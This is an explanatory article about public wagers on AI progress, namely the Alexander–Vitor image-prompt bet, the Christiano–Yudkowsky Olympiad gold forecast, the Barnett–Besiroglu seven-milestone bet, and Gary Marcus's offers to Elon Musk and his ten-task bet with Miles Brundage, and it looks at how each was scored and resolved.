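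Vitor admitted he had been slightly too pessimistic about the models, but said he would have won with a two-year deadline. He is probably right, because DALL-E 3 was still one prompt short in January 2024 and the first report of a pass came that September. Alexander had expected the problem to go away within "a few months", but by his own grading it took about two and a half years. He won because the deadline allowed much more time than his forecast.

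### Ten tries per prompt

Marcus (2022) thought the test was too easy to prove much, complaining in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that Alexander had used only five prompts, allowed ten tries at each, and reported the best of several models. He preferred Winoground, a set of 1,600 items in which a model has to match two images to two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". None of the models its creators tested did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%. Winoground tests matching, though, so it would need some adapting to test how well a model draws.

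His complaint about the ten tries is a good one. A model with only a 1 in 15 chance of getting each image right has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and so about an even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. Repeated tries also help a model that puts the lipstick on the fox or the astronaut at random, since it would put it on the fox at least once in ten images more than 99.9% of the time. The rest of the scene would still have to be right in the same image, and DALL-E 3 failed to do that.

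The terms allowed Alexander to choose the best model, so Marcus's point about reporting the best of several affects how much anyone should conclude from the win, but not who won. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander answered that he had called the Imagen result only "some evidence" that ordinary progress could improve compositionality, and granted that Marcus had made useful points about how sure to be after five examples. He also rejected the suggestion that Google had used him for publicity, since he had begged for someone to run the prompts.

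### Did the prompts leak?

GPT-4o's first-try success resolved the complaint about ten tries, but not the newer complaint that by 2025 the five prompts had been public for three years. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but called the wager "a stupid bet", because a developer can always add training data for a known problem without solving the general one. He also warned that published prompts can leak into training data, which is known as data contamination. Caplan had guarded against this by giving GPT-4 an exam that had never been online.

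Marcus backed this up with new prompts. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and a bicycle that should have had no wheels had one. GPT-4o also made mistakes when he asked it to label the parts of things. But he found it much better than DALL-E 2, and it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

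Alexander replied that it was easy to show GPT-4o succeeding on other prompts of similar difficulty. A reader who suspected contamination suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. This prompt has the same structure as the fox prompt but different nouns, so it fairly tests whether the model had merely learned the fox picture. A handful of such examples is still a small sample, as Marcus could object.

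Marcus's stage prompt was both new and much harder than Alexander's, so his failures don't show that contamination helped GPT-4o. The prompt called for five figures, most with the wrong number of some part. A better test would vary novelty and difficulty separately, and Alexander had already done something close to this. In the post announcing his win, he described asking GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper in its hands, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. GPT-4o got the scene wrong even though nearly everything in it came from the published prompts. It had succeeded with the unfamiliar diver and rabbit, which suggests that the number of things to keep track of mattered more than whether the prompt had leaked.

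The pictures people had posted with the prompts would also have made poor training material, since most were failed attempts. The clearest exceptions were the cats that Surge's raters had accepted and the raters' own drawings of a robot farmer. OpenAI could have commissioned correct pictures, but there is no evidence that it did.

Alexander and Vitor could have prevented the problem in 2022. One reader later suggested writing ten prompts and publishing five of them, chosen at random, so that everyone could follow the models' progress. Gwern would keep the other five secret for the final test.

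## The Christiano–Yudkowsky wager on a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked their credibility, but no money, on competing forecasts of whether an AI finished before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would reach the contest's gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The IMO sets six new problems every July for hundreds of the world's best school-age mathematicians, so neither they nor such an AI can memorise the answers beforehand.

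Contestants get three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours per day. A full solution earns 7 points, so the maximum is 42. The IMO says the problems are planned to increase in difficulty in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so Problem 6 is usually the hardest. Gold usually takes five full solutions, but four are sometimes enough because the required score changes from year to year.

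### Looking for something to disagree about

Christiano works on making advanced AI safe and competed in the Olympiad in 2008. He and Yudkowsky both think advanced AI could be very dangerous, but they disagree about how suddenly it will arrive. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a forum post about their debates, describes Christiano as a gradualist who expects continuous progress and Yudkowsky as expecting an abrupt change around human level. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky had been having versions of this argument since at least 2008, when he debated Robin Hanson, who thought AI would change the world gradually, as farming and industry had.

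They had trouble turning this into a bet. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, such as $10 trillion spent on training a single model, but these were too far off to settle a bet soon. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, wrote that they had also looked for events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, and found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". A bet on an Olympiad gold would at least resolve by a set date. Yudkowsky thought theorem-proving might need only one good idea before it could improve very quickly.

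In November 2021, Christiano first put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%. He soon put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at under 4%. Then he went through the ten Olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020 and found them easier for a machine than he had expected. He could imagine a very impressive theorem-prover getting gold on two of them, and thought another four were tough but possible. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for a harder milestone, solving the "hardest problem" at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

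Yudkowsky spent less time on his number. Someone told him that Metaculus forecasters gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, and he doubled that figure.

Both men therefore expected no gold, but they could still have bet money on it. If Yudkowsky had risked $12 to win $88 on a gold, he would have broken even at a 12% chance of gold and Christiano at an 88% chance of no gold, and each would have expected to profit.

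### Epistemic credit

Christiano kept score in "epistemic credit" instead. The idea is to ask how much an observer should shift trust from one forecaster to the other after seeing the result. If the two forecasters gave the actual outcome probabilities *p* and *q*, the first gains

log₂(*p* / *q*)

bits of credit over the second. One bit means that the first forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability that the second did.

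| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit to Christiano |

An observer who trusted the two men equally beforehand would give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight after a gold, but would give Christiano only about 52% after four years without one. This difference is fair because Christiano was much more likely to win. The observer's forecast of a gold would be the average of the two men's forecasts, or 12%. Before rounding, a 12% chance of moving 17 percentage points towards Yudkowsky exactly balances an 88% chance of moving 2 points towards Christiano.

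A commenter translated this into play money. If each man starts with 1,000 units and Christiano loses 333 if an AI wins gold, they end up with 667 and 1,333, a ratio of one to two. At odds of 9:1, Christiano would win only 37 if no AI won gold.

Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, which made the score ambiguous. Christiano asked him to publish a higher figure beforehand if he wanted more credit for a gold. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. With a forecast of 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits if an AI won gold, but Christiano would have gained 0.44 bit if none did.

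Another commenter objected that observers shouldn't double either forecaster's weight over this, because neither had put much work into the question. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 after a gold, and Christiano's by 1.005 otherwise. Christiano largely agreed, and he softened the advice about doubling and moved it to a footnote. He explained that the arithmetic compares two people who have each thought for a few hours, while observers care about whose picture of AI is better. Observers also have other evidence about both men, which overlaps with this result.

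The objection seems right, particularly because Yudkowsky got his 16% by doubling somebody else's number.

### What would count as gold

The two forecasts started from the *IMO Grand Challenge*, a preliminary set of rules for an AI contestant. Both the problems and the AI's answers must be in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The AI gets the same time as a human and no partial credit. Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the IMO.

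Yudkowsky called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano didn't care about open source either, but his forecast was for an AI "built before the IMO". An AI finished in October 2025 could satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

Christiano spelled out his reading shortly before the 2025 contest, in a long comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*:

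| Point | Christiano's reading |
|---|---|
| Language | Formal proofs in any system, or ordinary written proofs |
| Grading | A company could grade its own AI if the result looked defensible |
| Partial credit | None, though he wouldn't quibble over 6 points or 7 |
| Time | 4.5 hours for each day's problems |
| "Built" | The software and the computers exist, and someone has chosen the settings |
| Attempts | A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but a hundred companies could each make one |

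Christiano would have raised his estimate to about 10% if developers had been given until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 paper. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such an attempt, "we just weren't predicting the same event."

Traders also argued about whether an AI's result on a past contest could count. One wanted to give the 2024 problems to OpenAI's o3-mini and settle the market early if it got gold, provided the model had never seen them. Another objected that o3-mini did not exist before the 2024 contest. Christiano told the Manifold traders that only the 2025 contest could now count.

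Christiano defined the "hardest problem" as problem 6, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. He wanted to exclude problems that are hard for people but that software can solve mechanically. One commenter pointed out that a suitable program could prove problem 3 from 2005, an inequality, in a single line. Christiano conceded that there might be a 10% chance of such an inequality appearing as the hardest problem over four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Multiplied together, these give a 5% chance of success by this route alone, which is higher than his forecast for the whole milestone.

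The exception mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems, a silver-medal result. They solved problem 6, but under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted instead, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. They did not solve problem 3. Some of their solutions also took up to three days.

### Two scores of 35

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both systems were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. They solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

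OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Willison reproduced the announcement, which described the system as an experimental research model. Three former Olympiad medallists had graded each of OpenAI's proofs independently and then agreed on the scores. DeepMind announced its result two days later. It had worked with the organisers, whose coordinators graded its proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score of 35 points.

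The threshold for gold was 35 points, and one lost point would have turned gold into silver, so it matters who did the grading. The wager required only one successful AI, and the official coordinators graded DeepMind's answers. Doubts about OpenAI's panel, which OpenAI chose itself, therefore don't affect the outcome.

The mathematician Terence Tao raised the broader concern that a team's results can change enormously if its leader gives it more time, rewrites the questions, or submits only the best of several answers, and that a team that fails can withdraw without telling anyone. He declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed in advance. Tao's concern is a good reason not to rank the two models against each other or against the students. It matters less for the wager, because Christiano had said beforehand that he would give companies the benefit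 of the doubt on attempts made within a week.

Yudkowsky would have lost under the Grand Challenge's original rules. One Lean user wrote in a discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that nobody was claiming to have met the challenge's conditions, especially the open-source requirement.

### An unusually lopsided paper

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold revealed little about progress because of the problems that happened to come up. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

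| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | Both AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

An Olympiad normally has two hard problems. The 2025 Olympiad had five problems rated 25 or below on Chen's scale, which had happened only once before since 2000, and one rated "brutal". AI systems could already solve problems at the easier level. In May, Google had reported that a model solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Because the 2025 Olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, its results couldn't show whether the new models were better than AlphaProof.

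Epoch AI saw a gain in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that computers could not check automatically. But the proofs mostly took the obvious approach. On problem 1, a person can see from a picture that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

Christiano had worried about this kind of luck in 2021, so he preferred to forecast the hardest problem. But luck helped that forecast too, since he might have lost on both forecasts if problem 6 had been an ordinary hard problem, closer to the one AlphaProof solved in 2024. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so the models' failure to solve it didn't show that Christiano had forecast better than he had.

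### Christiano's confirmation

The Manifold market stood at 45% shortly before the contest and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. According to a commenter on Christiano's original post, the market then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

The market would resolve to yes if either of the two men acknowledged a success. One trader complained that this biased it towards yes, and the market's creator confirmed that it would resolve to yes even if the two men disagreed. The acknowledgement came from the man who lost credit by giving it, so the bias did no harm.

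Before the contest, Yudkowsky told traders on Manifold that he expected to work out with Christiano how their debate had been settled, and hoped the two of them would write it up. As of December 2026, neither appears to have published an account, and Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have commented on the resolution.

Christiano had explained part of his error in his comment before the contest. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they differed most. He also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought a gold would most likely come from a traditional theorem-prover in a year when four solutions were enough, but language models reached gold in a year that required five.

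In 2022 Christiano had also said that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, with smaller changes if the hardest problem remained unsolved. The second increase is harder to justify if Epoch AI is right that the models reached gold through a series of small improvements, because gradualists expect AI to advance that way. Yudkowsky was closer on how soon it would happen, but a forecast with a single date can't show whether progress was fast and steady or came in a jump.

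Yudkowsky's 16% was also well below some other forecasts. In early 2022, a trader reported selling the Manifold market down from 58% to 40%. By Christiano's measure, a forecaster who stayed at 40% gained log₂(0.40/0.16), or about 1.3 bits, over Yudkowsky.

A year later, in July 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported a perfect score by a model from RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) credited a Huawei system with full marks as well. The outcome to which Christiano gave a 4% chance did not occur in the four contests his forecast covered. It would have occurred in the fifth, because a perfect score includes whichever problem his rule would have chosen as the hardest.

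## A wager on benchmark scores against short timelines

An Olympiad gold medal was also one of seven milestones in a cash bet that Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher of AI trends, offered on LessWrong in April 2022. A recent post there had given a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and had urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022) called this "strongly overstated". Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of the seven milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. Barnett later made another bet on AI against Caplan, and Besiroglu made one with the mathematician Daniel Litt.

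### The seven milestones

Three of the milestones are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models.

| Milestone | What it involves | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology | Over 80% in every subject |
| MATH | High-school competition problems | Over 90%, without a calculator |
| APPS | Programming problems; only the hardest, "competition" level counts | Over 80% solved with the first program submitted, which must pass every test |
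| Olympiad | The IMO, on Christiano's criteria but with no open-source rule | Gold medal |
| Training run | The computing that goes into building a single model | Over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or $1 billion at cloud rental prices |
| Dishes | A robot loads a dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes in a cabinet | Under 1% errors, in less than 120% of a person's time |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

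Barnett said that he and Besiroglu had relied on benchmarks because these seemed neutral. Even someone who expects AI to take over suddenly, with almost no economic effect beforehand, would expect it to do well on tests first. They put much less work into the thresholds. Barnett hadn't looked through the MATH problems and thought that guessing would score 20% on MMLU, when it scores 25%. He had meant the driving threshold to describe human-level performance, and later decided that 100,000 miles was too short because most people drive much further in their lives. But a "major mistake" included anything that would stop the car from reaching its destination, and one reader doubted that most people could drive that far without a risky blunder.

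Readers disagreed widely about how hard the milestones were. One expected all seven by 2024. Another, who worked with robots, expected none by 2026 and only the expensive training run by 2030.

### Who accepted, and at what odds

Two people took the bet. Tomás B. risked $500 to win $500 on the 2026 deadline. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on a second version, with the same list and a deadline of 1 January 2030. To break even on average, he needed a 75% chance that at least two of the milestones would happen. Barnett said he expected to lose this version but thought it was profitable at those odds, because he and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

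Barnett was later surprised that so few people had accepted the bet. One reader had pointed out that the alarm post gave a probability of about 30%, so its author could turn down a bet that required a probability of 75% without contradiction. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, and that anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely than that.

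The return was also poor. Winning $500 on $1,500 after nearly eight years is about 3.8% a year. People who expect a catastrophe would also expect to have little use for money afterwards. Besiroglu had proposed a series of two-year contracts to make long bets more attractive, but these wouldn't make winnings any more useful after a catastrophe.

Another reader offered to take the 2030 version of the bet on the condition that a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would cancel it. Less than a year later, someone asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 counted as a slowdown, and that reader wasn't sure.

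### Why two events were enough

Barnett and Besiroglu could win only if at least six of the seven milestones failed to happen. Terms like these, under which one side needs every condition on a list or nearly every one, are called conjunctive. They are harder to satisfy than the individual conditions suggest. If each milestone independently has a chance *q* of happening, the sceptics' chance of winning is

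*P* = (1 − *q*)⁷ + 7*q*(1 − *q*)⁶.

The first term is the chance that none of the seven milestones happens, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. The last column of the table gives the opposite extreme, in which either all seven happen or none do.

| Chance of each milestone | Sceptics win if independent | Sceptics win if all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 90% |
| 20% | 58% | 80% |
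| 23% | 50% | 77% |
| 34% | 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 6% | 50% |

If the milestones had been independent, someone who thought each was only 23% likely should have been indifferent to the even-money bet. They were surely correlated, since a model that reasons better will do better at both mathematics and programming, and the correlation helped the sceptics.

But the milestones weren't equally likely either, and the easiest two mattered most. If two of them had independent 80% chances and the other five were impossible, the sceptics would lose 64% of the time. Adding a dishwashing robot to the list didn't make them any less likely to lose to a model that was good at mathematics.

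### How Barnett came to expect defeat

Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH in June 2022, less than three months after the offer. The previous record was 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. He also learned that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so the low record was weak evidence of what newer models could do. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, which are exactly the break-even probabilities for the two bets. His median date for AGI moved by only a few years.

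In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he wrote that ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier for language models than he had thought. He had also underestimated how much companies might spend on training, and he now expected regulation to delay AI's economic effects by three to ten years instead of twenty. His median estimate for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30% was now 2047.

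In March 2023, Barnett reviewed the list and concluded that five of the seven predictions had been poor when he made them, and that the Olympiad might be easier than Christiano had suggested. Only the robot prediction still seemed right to him. The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, it grows 128-fold in three and a half years, enough to turn an $8 million run into a $1 billion one if prices stay the same. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he attributed the mistakes to timelines that "were simply too long" and to not noticing that past trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed down a lot.

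Barnett underestimated language models, and so did most professional forecasters and AI researchers, who were surprised by progress in 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes commissioned forecasts of MATH scores for each June from 2022 to 2025.

### The concessions

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December. One of the two winners confirmed that Barnett and Besiroglu had paid. He said he would spend the money on AI safety research, but might return it if the future turned out better than he feared. The bettors settled the 2026 version more than two years before its deadline, so no adjudicator ruled on it.

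Neither Barnett nor Besiroglu had clearly lost when he conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. *Gemini* (2023), a Google technical report published the month Besiroglu conceded, listed 53.2% as the best MATH score in its comparison. Caplan had refused to concede to Barnett while Caplan still had a small chance of winning. Barnett thought that if he won this bet, it would probably be on a technicality, which wouldn't be very interesting, and he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

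### Counting the milestones

| Milestone | Apparent position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| MATH | Met in September 2024, unless leaked questions disqualify the score |
| Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| MMLU | Average well above 80%, but not every subject |
| APPS | No qualifying score published |
| Training run | No ruling |
| Dishes | No qualifying demonstration |
| Driving | No qualifying figures from Tesla |

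OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH. According to *HARP* (2024), which introduced a harder set of mathematics problems, o1 was tested on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. The wager's terms refer to "the MATH benchmark", but using the subset shouldn't change the outcome. If the 500 problems are a random sample, the sampling error is only about one percentage point, so o1 would almost certainly have passed 90% on the full set. The best score on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels has since reached 98%, according to Epoch AI.

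The Olympiad gold in July 2025 brought the number of conditions met to two. On an ordinary reading of the terms, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the bet about five months before its deadline. In February 2025, when the MATH condition had already been met, Manifold traders gave them an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 2% chance of winning the 2030 bet.

The alarm post's author, who had by then retracted it, had named MMLU and APPS as the most likely milestones. Neither seems to have been met as written, for reasons largely unrelated to the models' abilities.

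The MMLU milestone was probably impossible to meet under the wager's terms. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions from each subject and found errors in 57 of the virology questions. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the virology sample, so a perfect virologist would score at most about 70%. Leading models scored 55% to 60% on the whole virology sample, but 86% to 93% on the questions without errors. To pass 80% on the original questions, a model would have to give many of the wrong answers in the key, most plausibly because it had memorised them, and the terms excluded models that had trained on the test.

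APPS had the opposite flaw. Barnett learned from DeepMind's AlphaCode paper that a program could pass all the tests for a problem without being correct, so the milestone was easier than it looked. But he had said in 2023 that he might still win if people stopped publishing results on his benchmarks, and researchers largely moved on from APPS to others. The best competition-level score listed in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey of the field, is 23.3%, from a method using GPT-4. By then o1 had outperformed 89% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces, so it would very probably have done far better on APPS than GPT-4 had.

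### Scores that still need a judge

o1's score of 94.8 on MATH was above the required 90, but the terms excluded any result that involved "cheating", which included breaking the rules in the benchmark's original paper and training on any of the test questions. The MATH questions had been public since 2021, and outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data for them. If a single leaked question were enough to exclude o1's score, and every later model had the same problem, the Olympiad gold would have been the only milestone met by the deadline, and Barnett and Besiroglu would have won.

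Readers of the offer argued about how serious the leakage was. One cited a 2024 study in which models did worse on MATH problems after researchers changed the numbers. Another replied that contest problems use convenient numbers, so changing them can make a problem harder for anyone. A further test used newly written school problems that matched an older benchmark in difficulty, and found little sign that GPT and Claude models had memorised the old ones. This makes it unlikely that leakage explains most of o1's score, but it can't establish that no question leaked, which the terms literally required.

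The rule about following the original procedure had also become hard to apply. The creators of MMLU used the probability a model gave to each answer. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that its testers had the models write out a letter instead, because companies such as Anthropic don't release those probabilities. On a strict reading of the rule, no score for Claude 3 could count. The ban on calculators is also hard to check. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the model can run code and search the web when used through Google's app, so an outsider testing it there couldn't be sure it hadn't used a calculator.

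The training-run milestone caused an argument within a year. In March 2023, a reader suggested that Britain's plan for a £900 million supercomputer might soon meet it. Barnett answered that the $1 billion had to be the cost of one training run, so a $2 billion machine that trained ten models wouldn't necessarily qualify. His detailed criteria support him, but the one-line version mentions "hardware that would cost $1bn", which could easily be read as the price of the machine. Any ruling would also have needed a "credible estimate" of the training run's cost, which companies rarely publish.

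If the bettors disagreed about the robot condition, they would email the first author of the paper or video and accept that person's judgement, although a developer has an interest in saying the robot qualifies. Helm-Burger had asked for an arbiter for the whole bet, but Barnett and Besiroglu don't appear to have named one.

### What the milestones were supposed to mean

In 2022, Barnett wrote that he would be "genuinely baffled" by anyone who thought AGI could be imminent while AI was still bad at driving, washing dishes and mathematical word problems. Critics replied that a dangerous AI might not need the good vision and physical control that driving and handling objects depend on, and that an AI that could write extremely good software might come first. By 2026, models had won gold at the Olympiad while the robot and driving milestones apparently remained unmet. This fits the critics'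 view that the list combined separate abilities, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous without the physical ones.

When Barnett conceded, a reader argued that he should now accept the alarm post's forecast of extreme danger between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. He said that over two years his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life. The second date was later because he thought regulation or war could hold back the use of even very impressive software. The seven milestones could not have tested that second forecast, since none of them measured how much people used AI or how it affected the economy.

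## Gary Marcus's wagers and the ten-task bet with Miles Brundage

Gary Marcus, who like Barnett and Besiroglu doubted that AGI was near, first challenged Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to a bet. Musk has never answered. Marcus later made a bet with Miles Brundage on ten tasks, which runs until the end of 2027.

### The offers to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He named five things that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, adapting a list he had written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University:

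- explain what is going on in a film
- answer questions about a novel, including ones that go beyond the literal text
- cook competently in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five.

Marcus's main technical argument was that systems that learn from data do well in common situations, because they have seen many examples of them, and badly in rare ones. Good results on common cases therefore make a problem look closer to solved than it is. As an example, he cited a Tesla that had recently driven into a $3 million jet at a nearly empty airport after its owner used a feature that summons the car. He thought people had many ways of reasoning from incomplete information that such systems lacked, and that seven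 years might be too short to invent them and make them work together.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa quickly matched Marcus's stake, and other experts soon added money, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet at Long Bets, which also hosts the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that Musk should either take the bet or admit that his forecast was a hunch, although people turn down bets for many reasons.

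The terms were still a draft. "In 2029" could mean the start or end of the year, and under the original letter Musk could have won with three specialised programs. In June 2024, Marcus added that a single system had to do all three tasks. He was free to change the offer because nobody had accepted it, but making the same change after someone had accepted would have started an argument.

Forecasters thought the offer favoured Musk. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten (2022) that Metaculus users expected AI to manage at least three of the tasks. He wrote that anyone else with $500,000 to bet could expect to make some money by taking Musk's place.

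Musk brought his date forward in April 2024. He told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". Musk was trying to raise billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI, at the time, as Morris (2024) noted in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against the forecast. Moments later the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, and Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, asked Musk whether he would accept. Musk again did not reply.

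This $10 million offer was 100 times as large as the first and much vaguer, because Marcus's letter didn't propose a test for being smarter than a human. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of AI forecasts, Taylor marked Musk's forecast "mostly false" and added that the uneven abilities of AI made it difficult to judge. The two sides would have argued over whether "mostly false" settled the bet.

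Musk has since predicted two later dates for AGI, reported in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) and by Fortune (2026). Marcus answered the most recent prediction with another offer of $1 million in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

| When | What Musk expected | Offer from Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI by 2029 | $100,000, rising to $500,000 with other people's money |
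| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | $1 million, rising to $10 million with Hankejh's |
| Late 2025 | AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026 | None reported |
| January 2026 | AGI in 2026, and AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030 | None reported |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | $1 million |

Marcus sees a pattern of Musk quietly moving the date back. Musk's forecasts may still be less wrong than that suggests. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to allow six to 18 months for anything those leaders expected in six. Allowing one to three times as long for Musk's April 2024 forecast gives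 a date between the end of 2025 and April 2029, a range that covers most of the time up to the date he first gave.

### The bet with Brundage

Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently advising on its readiness for AGI, and left in October 2024. On 30 December, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out ten tasks that he and Marcus had agreed on for a bet. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

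| | Task | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, including ones that go beyond the text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult |
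| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or a non-expert's requests | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | The very best |
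| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition | The very best |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition | The very best |
| 10 | Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The very best |

Four of the five tasks from 2022 are on the list. Marcus and Brundage left out the cooking task and everything else that involves physical action. They didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

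Marcus and Brundage also agreed from the start that ten unrelated programs wouldn't count. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, since people also need to see a few films before they can write one. The judges decide how general the systems are. A single model with different tools for different tasks would presumably qualify, but Marcus and Brundage don't say whether, for example, three models that share the work would.

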